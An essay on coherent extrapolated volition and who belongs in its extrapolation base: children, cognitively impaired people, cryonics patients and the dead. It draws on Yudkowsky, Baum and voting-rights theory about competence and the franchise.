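# Who counts as humanity when its values are extrapolated: children, people with cognitive impairment and the dead

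## What does it mean to be counted when humanity's values are extrapolated?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an extremely powerful artificial intelligence. The AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and it would act where those wishes agree. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) introduced CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an alternative to having programmers write their own moral rules for a machine that might shape everyone's future.

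The difficulty lies in the word "humankind", which includes six-month-old babies, people with dementia who no longer hold the preferences they lived by, and people who have had a severe intellectual disability from birth. Most of the humans who have ever lived are dead. Any version of the proposal has to settle whether all these people's own values go into the result and, if so, how anyone could find out what those values are. Lawyers, doctors and political philosophers have long argued over closely related questions, mostly about votes, medical treatment and wills.

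### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with a single person. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but a friend who wants to help him knows that it is in box B. If the friend hands over box A, Fred gets what he asked for and is disappointed. He would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was, so in that sense he wants box B even while asking for box A. Yudkowsky calls this kind of want Fred's volition, as distinct from his decision. An extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more the person they wish to be.

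That last clause requires more than the example of the boxes suggests. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation and Fred really hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The extrapolation can't reach that answer just by giving Fred facts, such as where the diamond is. It has to change his character in a direction he endorses.

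Yudkowsky then takes a more extreme case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question is what the code of a good AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, including answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs. Even so, today's Fred has relevant wishes. He would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, although he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

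The box case is easy because Fred already wants a diamond. That want doesn't change when the friend corrects a belief, so the extrapolation only has to work out where it leads. With the hunter-gatherer, much of the answer depends on what happens to him during his education. An infant may have no settled want that an extrapolation could hold fixed while everything else changes.

### Spread, muddle and distance

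Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he admits are makeshift, to describe how well an extrapolation goes. One is spread, which is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated volition is. There is spread if someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, but not if they will predictably want one or predictably not want one. Another is muddle, which is how far a volition contradicts itself. Someone is muddled if they would turn the banana down if they got it but complain bitterly if they didn't.

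Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need a long education and a lot of argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would not understand it at all. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, and his wish not to kill Steve is at a medium one.

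Spread and muddle can vary separately. A seventeen-year-old who might become a monk or a soldier, and be at peace with either life, has a lot of spread and no muddle. A man who demands to go home while sitting in his own kitchen, and is distressed by both staying and leaving, is muddled but has little spread, because there is little doubt about what he will say next.

### Why coherence is not a majority vote

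To extend the extrapolation from Fred to humanity, Yudkowsky adds that the people in it should have "grown up farther together". The AI is supposed to model how people would influence one another, since nobody would consider the person you would become alone in a padded cell to be your better self. It then looks for places where the resulting wishes converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, explicitly starts from currently existing humans and has them know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments and understand themselves perfectly. Nearly all of them might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips. The AI should leave people alone on matters where they might never agree, such as pizza toppings.

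In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposes weighing agreements among people's extrapolated volitions rather than holding an election among improved versions of everybody. An agreement gains weight as more people share it, as they hold it with stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy, and as their volitions on the point have less spread and muddle. Active disagreement reduces that weight, but by less if the opponents are muddled. A minor, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference among 10%. Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to keep the world out of a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one, and he gives a distant, barely comprehensible future self more authority to say "don't" than to demand something specific.

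Under these rules, people whose inclusion is in doubt can be counted and still have very little influence on the result. A newborn's volition could presumably turn out in a great many ways, and nearly any version of it would be impossible to explain to the newborn. A person with advanced dementia may want contradictory things within an hour. Even if the designers included both, spread, muddle and distance would discount most of what they contributed, except perhaps where the extrapolation produced a firm refusal.

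In the same essay, Yudkowsky reports changing his mind about these rules and reclassifies them as features of a pleasant world that humanity might choose to live in. He writes that they might still appear in the AI's starting program, but only if they didn't make that program too hard to rewrite. How much weight to give a muddled or widely spread volition is therefore an open design question.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

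Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, treats CEV as a case of social choice, a procedure for deriving one group decision from many individual views. He argues that society has many possible aggregate views, rather than a single one for an AI to discover, and that the result depends on three decisions: standing (whose values to include), measurement (how to identify each member's values) and aggregation (how to combine them). In CEV, the people with standing make up the extrapolation base, the set of individuals whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines.

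Values are hard to measure even in healthy adults. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned her values by watching her would speed, while one that learned them from a questionnaire would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which the measured rates ranged from minus 6% a year to infinity, partly because the researchers used different methods. CEV is another approach to measurement, applied to an idealised version of the person. Baum doubts that idealising always helps, since careful reflection has led at least one moral philosopher, David Benatar, to conclude that having children is wrong. When nobody can observe or question an individual, Baum sees little alternative to a proxy who tries to say what that individual would want.

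For aggregation he uses a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Three people rank three options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle. The same table also shows how standing can change the outcome. If we exclude Z, perhaps because Z is nine years old, the two people left both prefer B to C. Although neither of them has changed their mind, Z's favourite, C, is no longer a contender.

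The rule for combining people's values can matter even more than whose values are included. One candidate is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each view has a limited amount of influence and can use most of it on the issues it cares about most. A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one version of this model. Suppose that a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if bargaining fails, and that 1% of members sincerely want everyone else to suffer. Suppose also that this suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and having no resources but suffering no harm is worth 0, failed bargaining is worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to the other 99%. They would therefore do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for a promise of no harm, even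 though the rule counts everyone.

### Having standing and having someone who cares

People often answer worries about exclusion by saying that those included would look after those left out. Arbital gives the example of animals, which CEV excludes from the extrapolation base. It answers a vegan's objection by arguing that most people would gain very little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so even a small minority that strongly opposed such harm should be able to prevent it. But that minority would have to use some of its bargaining strength to do so.

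A person has standing if their own values feed into the result. Someone without standing can still be protected if people with standing care about them, but that protection uses some of the protector's limited influence and competes with whatever else the protector wants. It also follows the protector's idea of what is good for the outsider. A person with standing has influence of their own, so their values can count against what others want, including the people who love them.

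The difference between having standing and being cared about by those who have it may be small in practice. Baum thinks that leaving children out might not matter much so long as their parents have standing, because parents put so much into their children's success. He worries more about future generations, whom people tend to value less. Standing is also not always worth more than care, because some people who have it might still depend on the concern of others. Yudkowsky suspects that the volitions of infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease, extrapolated strictly on their own, might lack the moral and social complexity even to want what the rest of us would call rescue.

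### Who decides who decides

Baum argues that the AI can't settle the membership question itself, even if it is cleverer than its designers, because it would have to consult somebody, and choosing whom to consult is the choice at issue. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem, the question of who should be in the group that makes a democratic decision. The group can't settle this by voting, because it has to exist before it can vote.

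Yudkowsky largely accepts the point, writing that the decision to hand decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He hopes the starting membership need not be final, since the billions now alive could choose, once extrapolated, to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, for example. He also sees a real possibility that 80% of humanity would form one coherent bloc and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He says different starting memberships might converge on the same outcome or might settle into different stable ones. If they would all converge, the process would correct an initial error about infants. Nobody knows whether they would, so the choice of initial members could have permanent consequences.

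There are two rival principles for deciding who belongs on such a list. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Baum treats a version of this as the main fairness argument for consulting society at all, and illustrates it with the slogan "no taxation without representation". Under the other principle, everyone who is subject to a decision, meaning bound by it, should have a say. A tariff on imported steel can ruin a foreign steelworker who is not subject to the law that imposes it, so she has a claim to a say under the first principle but not the second. The tax slogan fits either principle, since people who pay a tax are both affected and bound by it.

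The two principles give very different electorates for ordinary governments, but nearly the same one for the kind of AI Yudkowsky has in mind, at least among the living. He imagines it setting a few background rules for the whole world, as basic to life as the present rule that people grow old and weak. Everyone alive would be affected by these rules and subject to them, a baby as much as her grandmother and probably for longer. Neither principle by itself gives a reason to exclude a living human being because of age or impairment. Excluding anyone on those grounds requires a further premise, such as that only those who can use a say should have one. The dead are harder to place, because no rule can bind them now and philosophers dispute whether anything can still affect them.

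In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observes that "everybody" does not yet answer the question of whose volitions to include. He asks about embryos and fetuses, people who are brain-dead or in a permanent vegetative state, and patients with severe dementia. He also asks about people who have died, people not yet born, higher animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials. Some patients have had surgery that cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, and Bostrom wonders whether each half should get its own weight, and whether that weight should equal a whole person's. This last question is about how much someone counts once they are included, and it could come up for anyone whose volition is partial or divided.

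Arbital's version includes very young children in the extrapolation base and excludes the dead. The reasons concern fairness and agreement among the living more than anyone's mental capacities.

### How many people are at stake

People whose standing is open to question make up a large share of the living population. Minors are by far the largest group, with about 2.4 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people under 18, or nearly three in ten. Well over 50 million people have dementia. Estimates of intellectual disability vary with the definition, but even 1% of the population would be more than 80 million people, many of them children already included in the 2.4 billion.

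Leaving children out would also shift influence from younger countries to older ones. About half of Nigeria's roughly 240 million people are under 18, compared with only about one in seven of Japan's roughly 122 million. Counting every person equally gives the following.

| | Minors in | Minors out |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 240 million (2.9% of the world) | 120 million (2.0%) |
| Japan | 122 million (1.5%) | 105 million (1.8%) |
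| Nigerians for each Japanese person | about 2.0 | about 1.1 |

An age limit of 18 looks neutral between nations, but it would change how much each one counts. Nigeria has about twice as many people as Japan, but almost the same number of adults. Excluding minors would reduce Nigeria's share of the total by close to a third and raise Japan's by about a fifth. Excluding people with dementia would have a much smaller effect in the opposite direction, since dementia is most common in older populations.

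These shares would not translate directly into influence, because CEV is not a headcount. The shift would affect the outcome only if young Nigerians' extrapolated wishes would differ from those of the adults around them, or if the number of people who share a wish matters, as it does under Yudkowsky's rules for coherence. Baum gives one reason to expect the generations to differ. Young people are generally more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people than their elders are, so an AI that learned its values only from adults would start out biased toward the less accepting view. Extrapolation might close that gap if older people would change their views once they knew more and had heard more arguments. It would be less likely to remove a difference that comes from what people love and where they grew up.

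## Why draw the line around everyone now alive?

The version of CEV on Arbital starts from the people alive now, and Yudkowsky defends this choice largely as a way to avoid a fight. People who disagree about morality all have reason to fear an AI that someone else builds, so he wants a starting point they could accept before anyone knows what the AI would do.

He compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One believes it is about 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and the other believes it is a million times smaller. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, and a number in between would satisfy neither. But both might accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, since each expects it to confirm his figure.

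In the moral case, people also have to agree on whose values to include. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition rather than Bob's. She can win over her neighbours only by persuading them that her volition is more likely than Bob's to match theirs. But if they care about that, they would do better to have their own volitions included. Yudkowsky thinks they would all end up at a Schelling point, the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of an option that people settle on without bargaining because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station.

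*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for extrapolating only a subset of humans, yet even it gives "all humankind" full marks as a Schelling point. But that phrase doesn't settle whether to include the dead, since Isaac Newton belongs to humankind as much as anyone now alive.

### The argument for leaving out the dead

Yudkowsky gives two arguments for a narrow base that excludes mammals, but he admits that, on their own, they would also justify the team building the AI in leaving out everyone except themselves. The first is that people who think mammals deserve a say could be mistaken. Extrapolation would reveal the mistake, but giving mammals a say from the start might make it permanent. The second is that the extrapolated wishes of animals might be horrifying. Similarly, the team could be mistaken in thinking they owe the rest of humanity a say, and humanity's extrapolated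 wishes might horrify them.

Yudkowsky's main argument for drawing the line around everyone now alive is fairness among those who could quarrel over the AI. Other people can fund the project, let it go ahead, or get angry at a group that seems to be taking over the world, while cows can't.

Yudkowsky finds the dead harder to dismiss, because some of them helped. His example is I. J. Good, a British mathematician who died in 2009 and who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The dead's values are also much less likely to be alien than those of other animals. So Yudkowsky relies on the simplicity of the line. "Everyone still alive" includes everybody who is part of present politics, and the dead can't object to being left out. If it would be kind or fair to add the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, a supermajority of the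 extrapolated living can decide to do so.

The argument for including only people now alive has three premises: rivals could agree on "everyone alive" without negotiating, leaving out the dead loses the project no support, and the living can add the dead later if they would want to. But many living people can't support or oppose the project either.

In *What?*, an online discussion of whom CEV should include, one participant points out that if other people are included only for the sake of compromise, a small secret team has no need to include them, least of all the rivals it is racing. Another replies that those rivals, also working in secret, will reason the same way, and suggests agreements with enough surveillance to enforce them. This gives a secret team some reason to include its competitors, but no reason to include babies, who aren't running competing projects.

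### Why include the living who are powerless?

Yudkowsky nevertheless includes very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and "retrievable cryonics patients (if any)". Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures soon after legal death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Cryonics organisations hold a few hundred patients, and nobody knows whether any are retrievable.

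He gives four reasons. Much of CEV's appeal, he says, is that it is a way of not being a jerk, and ignoring the powerless living seems more jerkish than ignoring the powerless dead. The children, tribes and patients will also live in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them. Finally, including them keeps the boundary simple.

The remark about being a jerk expresses an intuition that the living matter more here but doesn't explain why, so it can't settle a disputed case. His other reasons are easier to test. The table below applies each of them separately to six people, along with his two considerations against including the dead.

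| | Can withdraw support? | Alive now? | Present in the future? | Might relatives take offence? | Could the living add them later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member of an uncontacted tribe | No | Yes | Yes | No, they haven't heard of AI either | Yes |
| Cryonics patient | No | Legally dead | Only if revival works | Yes | Yes, if the brain preserves enough |
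| Person with advanced dementia | No | Yes | Perhaps not for long | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who died yesterday | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if enough evidence survives |
| Someone who died in 1800 | No | No | No | Hardly | Perhaps, from whatever records remain |

If the ability to withdraw support were the only test, none of these six people would count, and the infant would be excluded for the same reason as the man who died in 1800.

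The possibility of adding people later would also be a reason for leaving infants out. If adults would want babies to count after thinking about it long enough, they could add the babies then, just as they could add Szilard. But Yudkowsky includes infants from the start, so he needs some further reason for treating them differently from the dead.

The offence of relatives would bring in most infants, but it makes their standing depend on having someone to be offended. An orphan with no family would lose out, and so would everyone in the uncontacted tribe. Meanwhile a woman whose husband died yesterday might be angrier about his exclusion than anyone else in the table, so this test would let in the recently dead. It measures the trouble relatives might cause, which is different from the claim of the person they are upset about. (Whether parents' care makes it unnecessary to count their children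 at all is a separate matter.)

Being present in the future looks like a much more promising test, though it doesn't pick out exactly the people now alive. An infant will probably live in the AI's world longer than any adult, Szilard won't live in it at all, and the test doesn't depend on mental abilities. But a child conceived next year will probably outlive today's grandmothers, and Yudkowsky's base leaves that child out. A man with a month to live and many people with advanced dementia may never see the AI's world, yet nobody proposes to drop them.

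This test is also somewhat circular when the AI is extremely powerful. Whether a cryonics patient will be present may depend on whether the AI tries to revive them, which depends on the values of the people who count. The patient would therefore have standing if the others wanted them back. Similarly, how long the person with dementia lives, and in what condition, may depend on what the AI decides to do about medicine.

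So future presence can fix the argument for including infants, but only if people must also be alive now to count. It explains why a living infant has a stake in the outcome. Requiring people to be alive now excludes those who don't exist yet and includes those who are about to die.

Cryonics complicates even this line. If two people died of the same illness yesterday and only one had a contract with a cryonics organisation, that person would have standing if preservation works, and the other wouldn't. A few hundred such patients would have little effect on the total among more than eight billion people. But by including them, Yudkowsky replaces the question of whether someone is alive with the question of whether they could ever be revived, which nobody can answer at present.

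Yudkowsky's design also gives some adults a vote that infants don't get. He worries that 90% of humanity might be happy to own artificial people as slaves, even after extrapolation. He suggests separately extrapolating the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and letting them vote yes or no on the result of extrapolating everyone. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards any part of a person's volition that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on that result too, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down.

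An infant would count in both extrapolations of humanity but have no share in the veto, because she has contributed nothing. Yudkowsky leaves open whether dead contributors such as Good would share in the veto. If they do, Good could help veto a plan for the future that he had no say in making.

### Is "everyone alive" an obvious meeting point?

In a comment under the Arbital article, a reader disputes the premise that rivals would agree to count everyone now alive without haggling. The reader imagines people with different proposals. One wants to give equal weight to each living person, and another wants to give equal weight to every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. A rich woman wants to weight people by their current influence. An old-fashioned man wants to give equal weight to every human who has ever lived. A woman with many children wants to include people who would have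 existed in future generations. The reader thinks these are a tiny fraction of the plausible options and that none is a strong Schelling point.

The commenter also thinks equal weighting is an odd way to secure cooperation. The natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break the agreement. Equal weights would drastically cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and these are the people best placed to wreck the project. The commenter compares this to someone who is about to become dictator of the world and doesn't want to be a jerk. This person could divide all resources equally among the living or leave things as they are, and people could justifiably object to either.

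The commenter thinks the objection to equal weights would stand even if AI made everyone very rich. That wealth would satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for resources however much there is. The reply under the comment describes the sections on selfish majorities and on why to include everyone as new additions, so Yudkowsky seems to have written his arguments about the dead and the powerless at least partly in answer to the comment.

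Counting everyone alive equally is easier than weighting people by influence or counting everyone who has ever lived. Weighting by influence would require a measure of influence, which investors would dispute. Counting everyone who has ever lived would require the AI to work out the wishes of more than 100 billion people, most of whom left no record of themselves. Negotiators in a hurry might well choose the living for this reason, but since they are all alive themselves, their choice would show only that the line is convenient for them.

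The commenter's standard would be worse for infants than Yudkowsky's is. A baby can't break an agreement, so she needn't be given any influence to keep her from breaking one. The case for including her in the base has to rest on fairness rather than bargaining power. But if fairness is a reason to count someone who can't make trouble, the dead can't be excluded just because they can't make trouble either. One would have to show that their claim is weaker than the baby's, perhaps because nothing can harm or benefit them any more, though philosophers dispute whether the dead are beyond harm and benefit.

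### Could the people who count correct the list?

A rough boundary matters less if the people inside it will later fix it. Yudkowsky thinks a mistaken exclusion is easier to repair than a mistaken inclusion. If leaving out Szilard is unfair, most people would presumably see this once they knew more and had thought longer, and they could then include him. But if including every mammal were a mistake, the mammals would have a say in whether to correct it.

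But Baum points out that the first group decides who joins it later. His example of men voting to enfranchise women supports both sides to some extent, because the men did eventually correct the exclusion, but in some places it took them a long time. Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections in February 1959, and approved it by about the same margin in February 1971, when still only men could vote on the question.

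Someone who trusts extrapolation could find this encouraging. The Swiss men who voted in 1959 had heard fewer arguments than those who voted in 1971, and an AI that extrapolated the 1959 voters' wishes might have reached the later answer straight away. But Swiss women had campaigned for decades and could argue with their husbands and sons. Babies and the dead can't do either, so somebody already in the extrapolation base would have to argue for them.

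Letting people in also reduces the existing members' influence. If 80 people count equally and admit another 20, each original member's share falls from 1.25% of the total to 1%, a loss of one fifth. Admitting all the dead on equal terms would leave the living with less than a tenth of the total. Extrapolation should remove a false belief that the outsiders have nothing to contribute, but it might not remove a member's wish to keep their own share. People who understood the arithmetic perfectly might hold on to that wish more firmly.

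The rule for making corrections matters as well. Yudkowsky wants a supermajority of the living before the AI adds the dead. Suppose this means two-thirds, and 60% of the extrapolated living would want the dead to count. That is too few, so the dead stay out. If instead the dead count unless two-thirds of the living vote to remove them, the 40% who object are too few, and the dead stay in. Everybody's wishes are the same in both cases, so the designers decide the outcome when they choose which side needs the supermajority. On Baum's account, they can't hand this decision over to the AI.

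The hope that mistakes will be corrected later is also no reason to start with the living rather than some other group. It would apply to any group wise enough to fix its own mistakes, including the contributors alone. Someone completely confident in it could start with one thoughtful adult.

One could make correction a required step. The AI would first extrapolate the living only on the question of who should count, and then extrapolate everyone in the resulting group on everything else. This would ensure that the question about the dead came up, but the living would still settle it alone, and anyone outside the first group would lack whatever protections come with membership. For example, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes giving each individual meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. Infants outside the first group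 would have no such influence while the adults decided whether to include them.

### Changing the count by killing people and having children

If the AI counts whoever is alive when it starts, people can change the result by changing who is alive. Baum (2024) examines this and other ways to rig such a system in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. He imagines two countries, one that puts its resources into AI research and another that puts them into weapons. The first country builds an advanced AI before anyone else does and generously designs it to follow the values of all current humans. The second country then kills everyone in the first, and the AI follows the values of the survivors.

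An attacker wouldn't have to go this far. Suppose the first country has 60 million people, the second has 40 million, and nobody else is alive. The second country could raise its share of the population from 40% to about 57% by killing 30 million people in the first. It could also overtake the first country without killing anyone, by having more than 20 million extra children.

Baum thinks the general prohibition on murder limits this danger, and that states would rarely kill on such a scale just to bias an AI. But they might make an exception for an AI powerful enough to decide the future. An attacker might also misjudge the consequences. For several decades, governments considered fighting nuclear wars before scientists discovered that the resulting nuclear winter could threaten every country, including the attacker.

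A rule that counts only the living gives no grounds by itself to condemn such an attack, because the victims no longer have standing. Baum observes that if all living adults have standing, killing people makes the count neither better nor worse. One can still object that a democratic society has outlawed murder, or that killing is wrong under another ethical theory. In an authoritarian country whose laws don't come from the people, only the second objection remains. Baum takes this as a reason not to rely on society's values alone. One alternative he describes is an AI that mainly tries to increase experienced well-being, and follows society's values wherever doing so wouldn't reduce well-being much.

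Extrapolation somewhat weakens the incentive to kill people, because killing them changes the result only if their extrapolated wishes would have differed from the survivors'. If everyone would converge on the same wishes after enough reflection, an attacker would gain nothing. But an attacker who merely suspected that people wouldn't converge would still have a motive.

Governments have long tried to influence births for political reasons. Baum mentions Israel's fertility policy, which aims in part to maintain a Jewish majority, and the many countries that have forcibly sterilised people to limit the size of certain groups. If infants count from birth, a faction can increase its numbers within a year, rather than waiting 18 years for a baby to count as an adult, by which time the AI may already be running. This would help the faction only if the babies' extrapolated volitions tended to match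 their parents' wishes, which isn't guaranteed.

### Would a fixed date remove the incentive?

The designers could instead count everyone who was alive on a particular date. This would discourage killing only if people who died after that date stayed in the base, since otherwise an attacker could still remove people by killing them. The AI would then have to extrapolate the values of some dead people, and it would need enough information about them. A killer who also destroyed the evidence of what the victims were like might still gain something.

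The date would also have to be in the past when the designers announced it. If they chose a date two years in the future, people could change who was counted by carrying out a massacre or having many more children before then. No one can change who was alive on a past date, but people might still try to get the designers to pick a different date, or seize the AI and change the list themselves.

But a past date leaves out children born since then. A date five years before the AI started would exclude every child under five, roughly 650 million people. A more recent date would exclude fewer, but even a one-year gap would leave out about 130 million births. The designers could add everyone born after the date, but that would restore the incentive to have children for the sake of the count. So they can't remove that incentive and also count every infant equally. They could tolerate the incentive,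 since having children is a slow and unreliable way to gain influence and doesn't require anyone to die.

Another option is to count everyone now alive, including all infants, and everyone who died after some past date. This would remove most of the incentive to kill without excluding any children. About 60 million people die each year, less than 1% of the living population, so the extra people would make little difference to the total in ordinary times but a large one after a massacre, when counting them matters most. The person in the table who died yesterday would count, even though she can't object and won't be present in the future.

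The same reasoning doesn't extend to the person who died in 1800, because nobody killed him to influence an AI and counting him now would not deter anyone. Baum has a separate complaint, about injustice, that does reach back that far. Without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, he argues, they would make up a much larger part of the world's population, perhaps a large majority in the Americas. He acknowledges that diseases from Africa and Eurasia make the numbers hard to estimate. He also writes that Indigenous peoples tend to place more intrinsic value on nonhumans and future generations, so their absence could change what an AI learns from the living. In his view, ignoring this means accepting that might makes right.

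Counting the dead would only partly answer this complaint. It would include the people who were killed, but not the descendants they would have had, who make up much of the missing population.

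## Must someone be able to judge in order to be counted?

The most common reason given for leaving children or some impaired adults out of the extrapolation base is that people must be able to judge well before they get a say. Political philosophers have mostly debated this claim in connection with the franchise, meaning the right to vote and the body of people who hold it.

### Voting as power over other people

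Someone who votes for a bad law helps to impose it on people who opposed it. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that a vote is therefore power over others, and he wanted voters to be able to read, write and do simple arithmetic. The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a similar case by comparing voters to jurors. A defendant could fairly complain if the jurors had ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same kind of complaint against an incompetent electorate.

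In *Democracy and its critics*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1989) used the case of children to argue that nobody can avoid a competence condition altogether when deciding who belongs to the "demos", the people who share in governing. Children have to obey the laws, but Dahl knew of nobody who seriously wanted them in the demos. An eight-year-old, he wrote, "can hardly be enlightened enough to participate equally with adults". His own demos includes all adults except people who are just passing through and people with a proven mental incapacity.

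The legal scholar Vivian Hamilton (2012), in *Democratic Inclusion, Cognitive Development, and the Age of Electoral Majority*, objects that Dahl uses an eight-year-old as his example and says nothing about older children. A condition that excludes an eight-year-old might well admit a 16-year-old. *Voting Rights for Children* (2016) adds that children are usually excluded on grounds of competence, but that there is no agreement on where the threshold should lie. If voters had to put the common good before their own, the electorate might shrink to a small group like Plato's philosopher rulers.

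In *What's So Funny about Voting Rights for Children?*, the philosopher Daniel Weinstock proposes a principle of minimal realism, which forbids excluding people for failing a standard that only an idealised democracy would meet. Many adults vote for whichever candidate they find more likeable, and they keep their right to vote. This makes it hard to justify excluding everyone under 18 for lacking judgement, because any threshold low enough for nearly every adult to pass would also admit many children.

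### López-Guerra's argument from fairness

In *Democracy and disenfranchisement*, the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra (2014) argues that a country with universal suffrage can't justify a blanket exclusion of minors and people with mental impairments. He argues this even though he doesn't believe universal suffrage is a basic moral right. In some realistic circumstances, he would accept a system that excluded most adults because they are largely uninformed.

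López-Guerra finds that the available evidence doesn't support the fear that letting these groups vote would lead to worse election results, even for a country that dropped its age and sanity requirements entirely. With the main practical reason for excluding them gone, he thinks fairness should decide. A fair distribution of votes includes everyone who has what he calls the franchise capacity, the ability to value being a voter and so to be hurt by exclusion. Fairness in running the election also gives a reason to exclude people who lack this capacity, because someone could train them to put a paper in a box without their really voting. Since age and diagnosis are poor guides to who has the capacity, he would relax the age and sanity requirements considerably.

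A nine-year-old who follows an election and resents having no part in it has the franchise capacity, but a baby doesn't. The capacity differs from competence, since the nine-year-old could care a great deal about voting and still vote foolishly.

The step about results is the weakest. No country has let large numbers of young children vote, so the lack of evidence that their voting does harm is only mildly reassuring. *Why Children Should be Allowed to Vote* argues that few children under ten would vote, and that if some parents told their children how to vote, those votes would partly cancel out because the parents would support different candidates. The second argument assumes that parents with many children have roughly the same politics as everyone else, which may not be true.

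The same paper uses a weaker condition than López-Guerra's, requiring only that a person can autonomously express a preference for one political initiative over another, whether or not they would gain anything from having a vote. It also requires consistency, so a trait can justify excluding a group only if people who already have the vote don't share it. Ignorance clearly fails this test. López-Guerra cites a study of 60 representative democracies in which 94% excluded children and none excluded the ignorant.

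### Amy, Brad and Chris

In *Competence and Equality* (2016), the philosopher Attila Mráz describes three members of a family. Amy is five. She likes some politicians on television more than others, and she wants safer playgrounds and free after-school care so that she can play with her friend Jenny. Her father, Brad, wants much the same but also has opinions about the minimum wage and income tax. Chris, Amy's second cousin, is 37 and has a severe mental disability. Doctors put most of his cognitive skills at the level of an 11-year-old. He thinks his parents work too hard, and they have explained that one candidate is promising them more time to rest.

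Most people would think it fine for Amy to have no vote and outrageous for Brad to have none, but Chris's case is difficult. Mráz has since framed this difficulty as a puzzle about three attractive claims: the right to vote rests on political equality, children's lack of capacity justifies excluding them, and every adult should have a vote. An account of the franchise seems able to accommodate only two of them.

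| Claims kept | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Equality, and votes for every adult | If Chris's abilities don't matter to his equal standing, Amy's shouldn't either |
| Equality, and excluding children for lack of capacity | The reason for excluding Amy may exclude Chris as well |
| Excluding children for lack of capacity, and votes for every adult | Chris's vote needs some basis other than equality |

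Mráz proposes different grounds for the two exclusions. Political equality, in his view, requires a vote for all adults, whatever their cognitive capacities, and permits a country to exclude children but doesn't require it. The requirement to exclude children comes from a separate principle of collective competence, under which the electorate as a whole must meet a minimal standard for making decisions. Mráz argues that this principle justifies excluding children but not any adults.

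One way to explain that difference is by the size of each group, though the principle need not rest on size. About a fifth of the British population is under 18, so adding all of them would change the electorate a great deal. Adults with severe cognitive impairments are a small fraction of that number, so including them doesn't make the electorate noticeably less competent. On this reading, though, Amy has no vote because there are so many other small children, while Chris has one because there are so few people like him. If an ageing country ever had as many voters with advanced dementia as it now has children, the principle would start to threaten adults' votes too. The principle would also give little support for excluding 16- and 17-year-olds, who are only about one in 45 of the population and are the most capable minors.

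### Three questions about an election

Testing individuals could replace some of the guesswork about groups. In *Capacity Testing as a Means for Increasing Political Inclusion*, the philosopher Nicholas Munn proposes an optional test for people the law currently bars from voting. Anyone who passed would get a full vote. People above the voting age would keep their vote without taking the test. Munn would also lower that age, perhaps to 14, though he thinks 16 is more politically feasible.

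He takes the standard from *Doe v. Rowe*, a 2001 case in which a US federal court struck down Maine's ban on voting by people under guardianship for mental illness. Under this standard, a person has the capacity to vote if they understand the nature and effect of voting and can make a choice. Psychiatrists have turned it into three questions:

- What will the people of your state do today to pick the next governor?
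- How will the winner be decided?
- Here are two candidates' positions. Which do you choose?

Each answer gets two points if it is right, one if it is partly right and none if it shows no understanding. For the governor question, "go to the polls and vote" earns two points, while saying that television presenters decide the result earns none. The pass mark is four out of six. Psychiatrists tried these questions on 33 people with Alzheimer's disease in 2005. People with mild disease generally did well, people with moderate disease had mixed results, and people with severe disease did badly.

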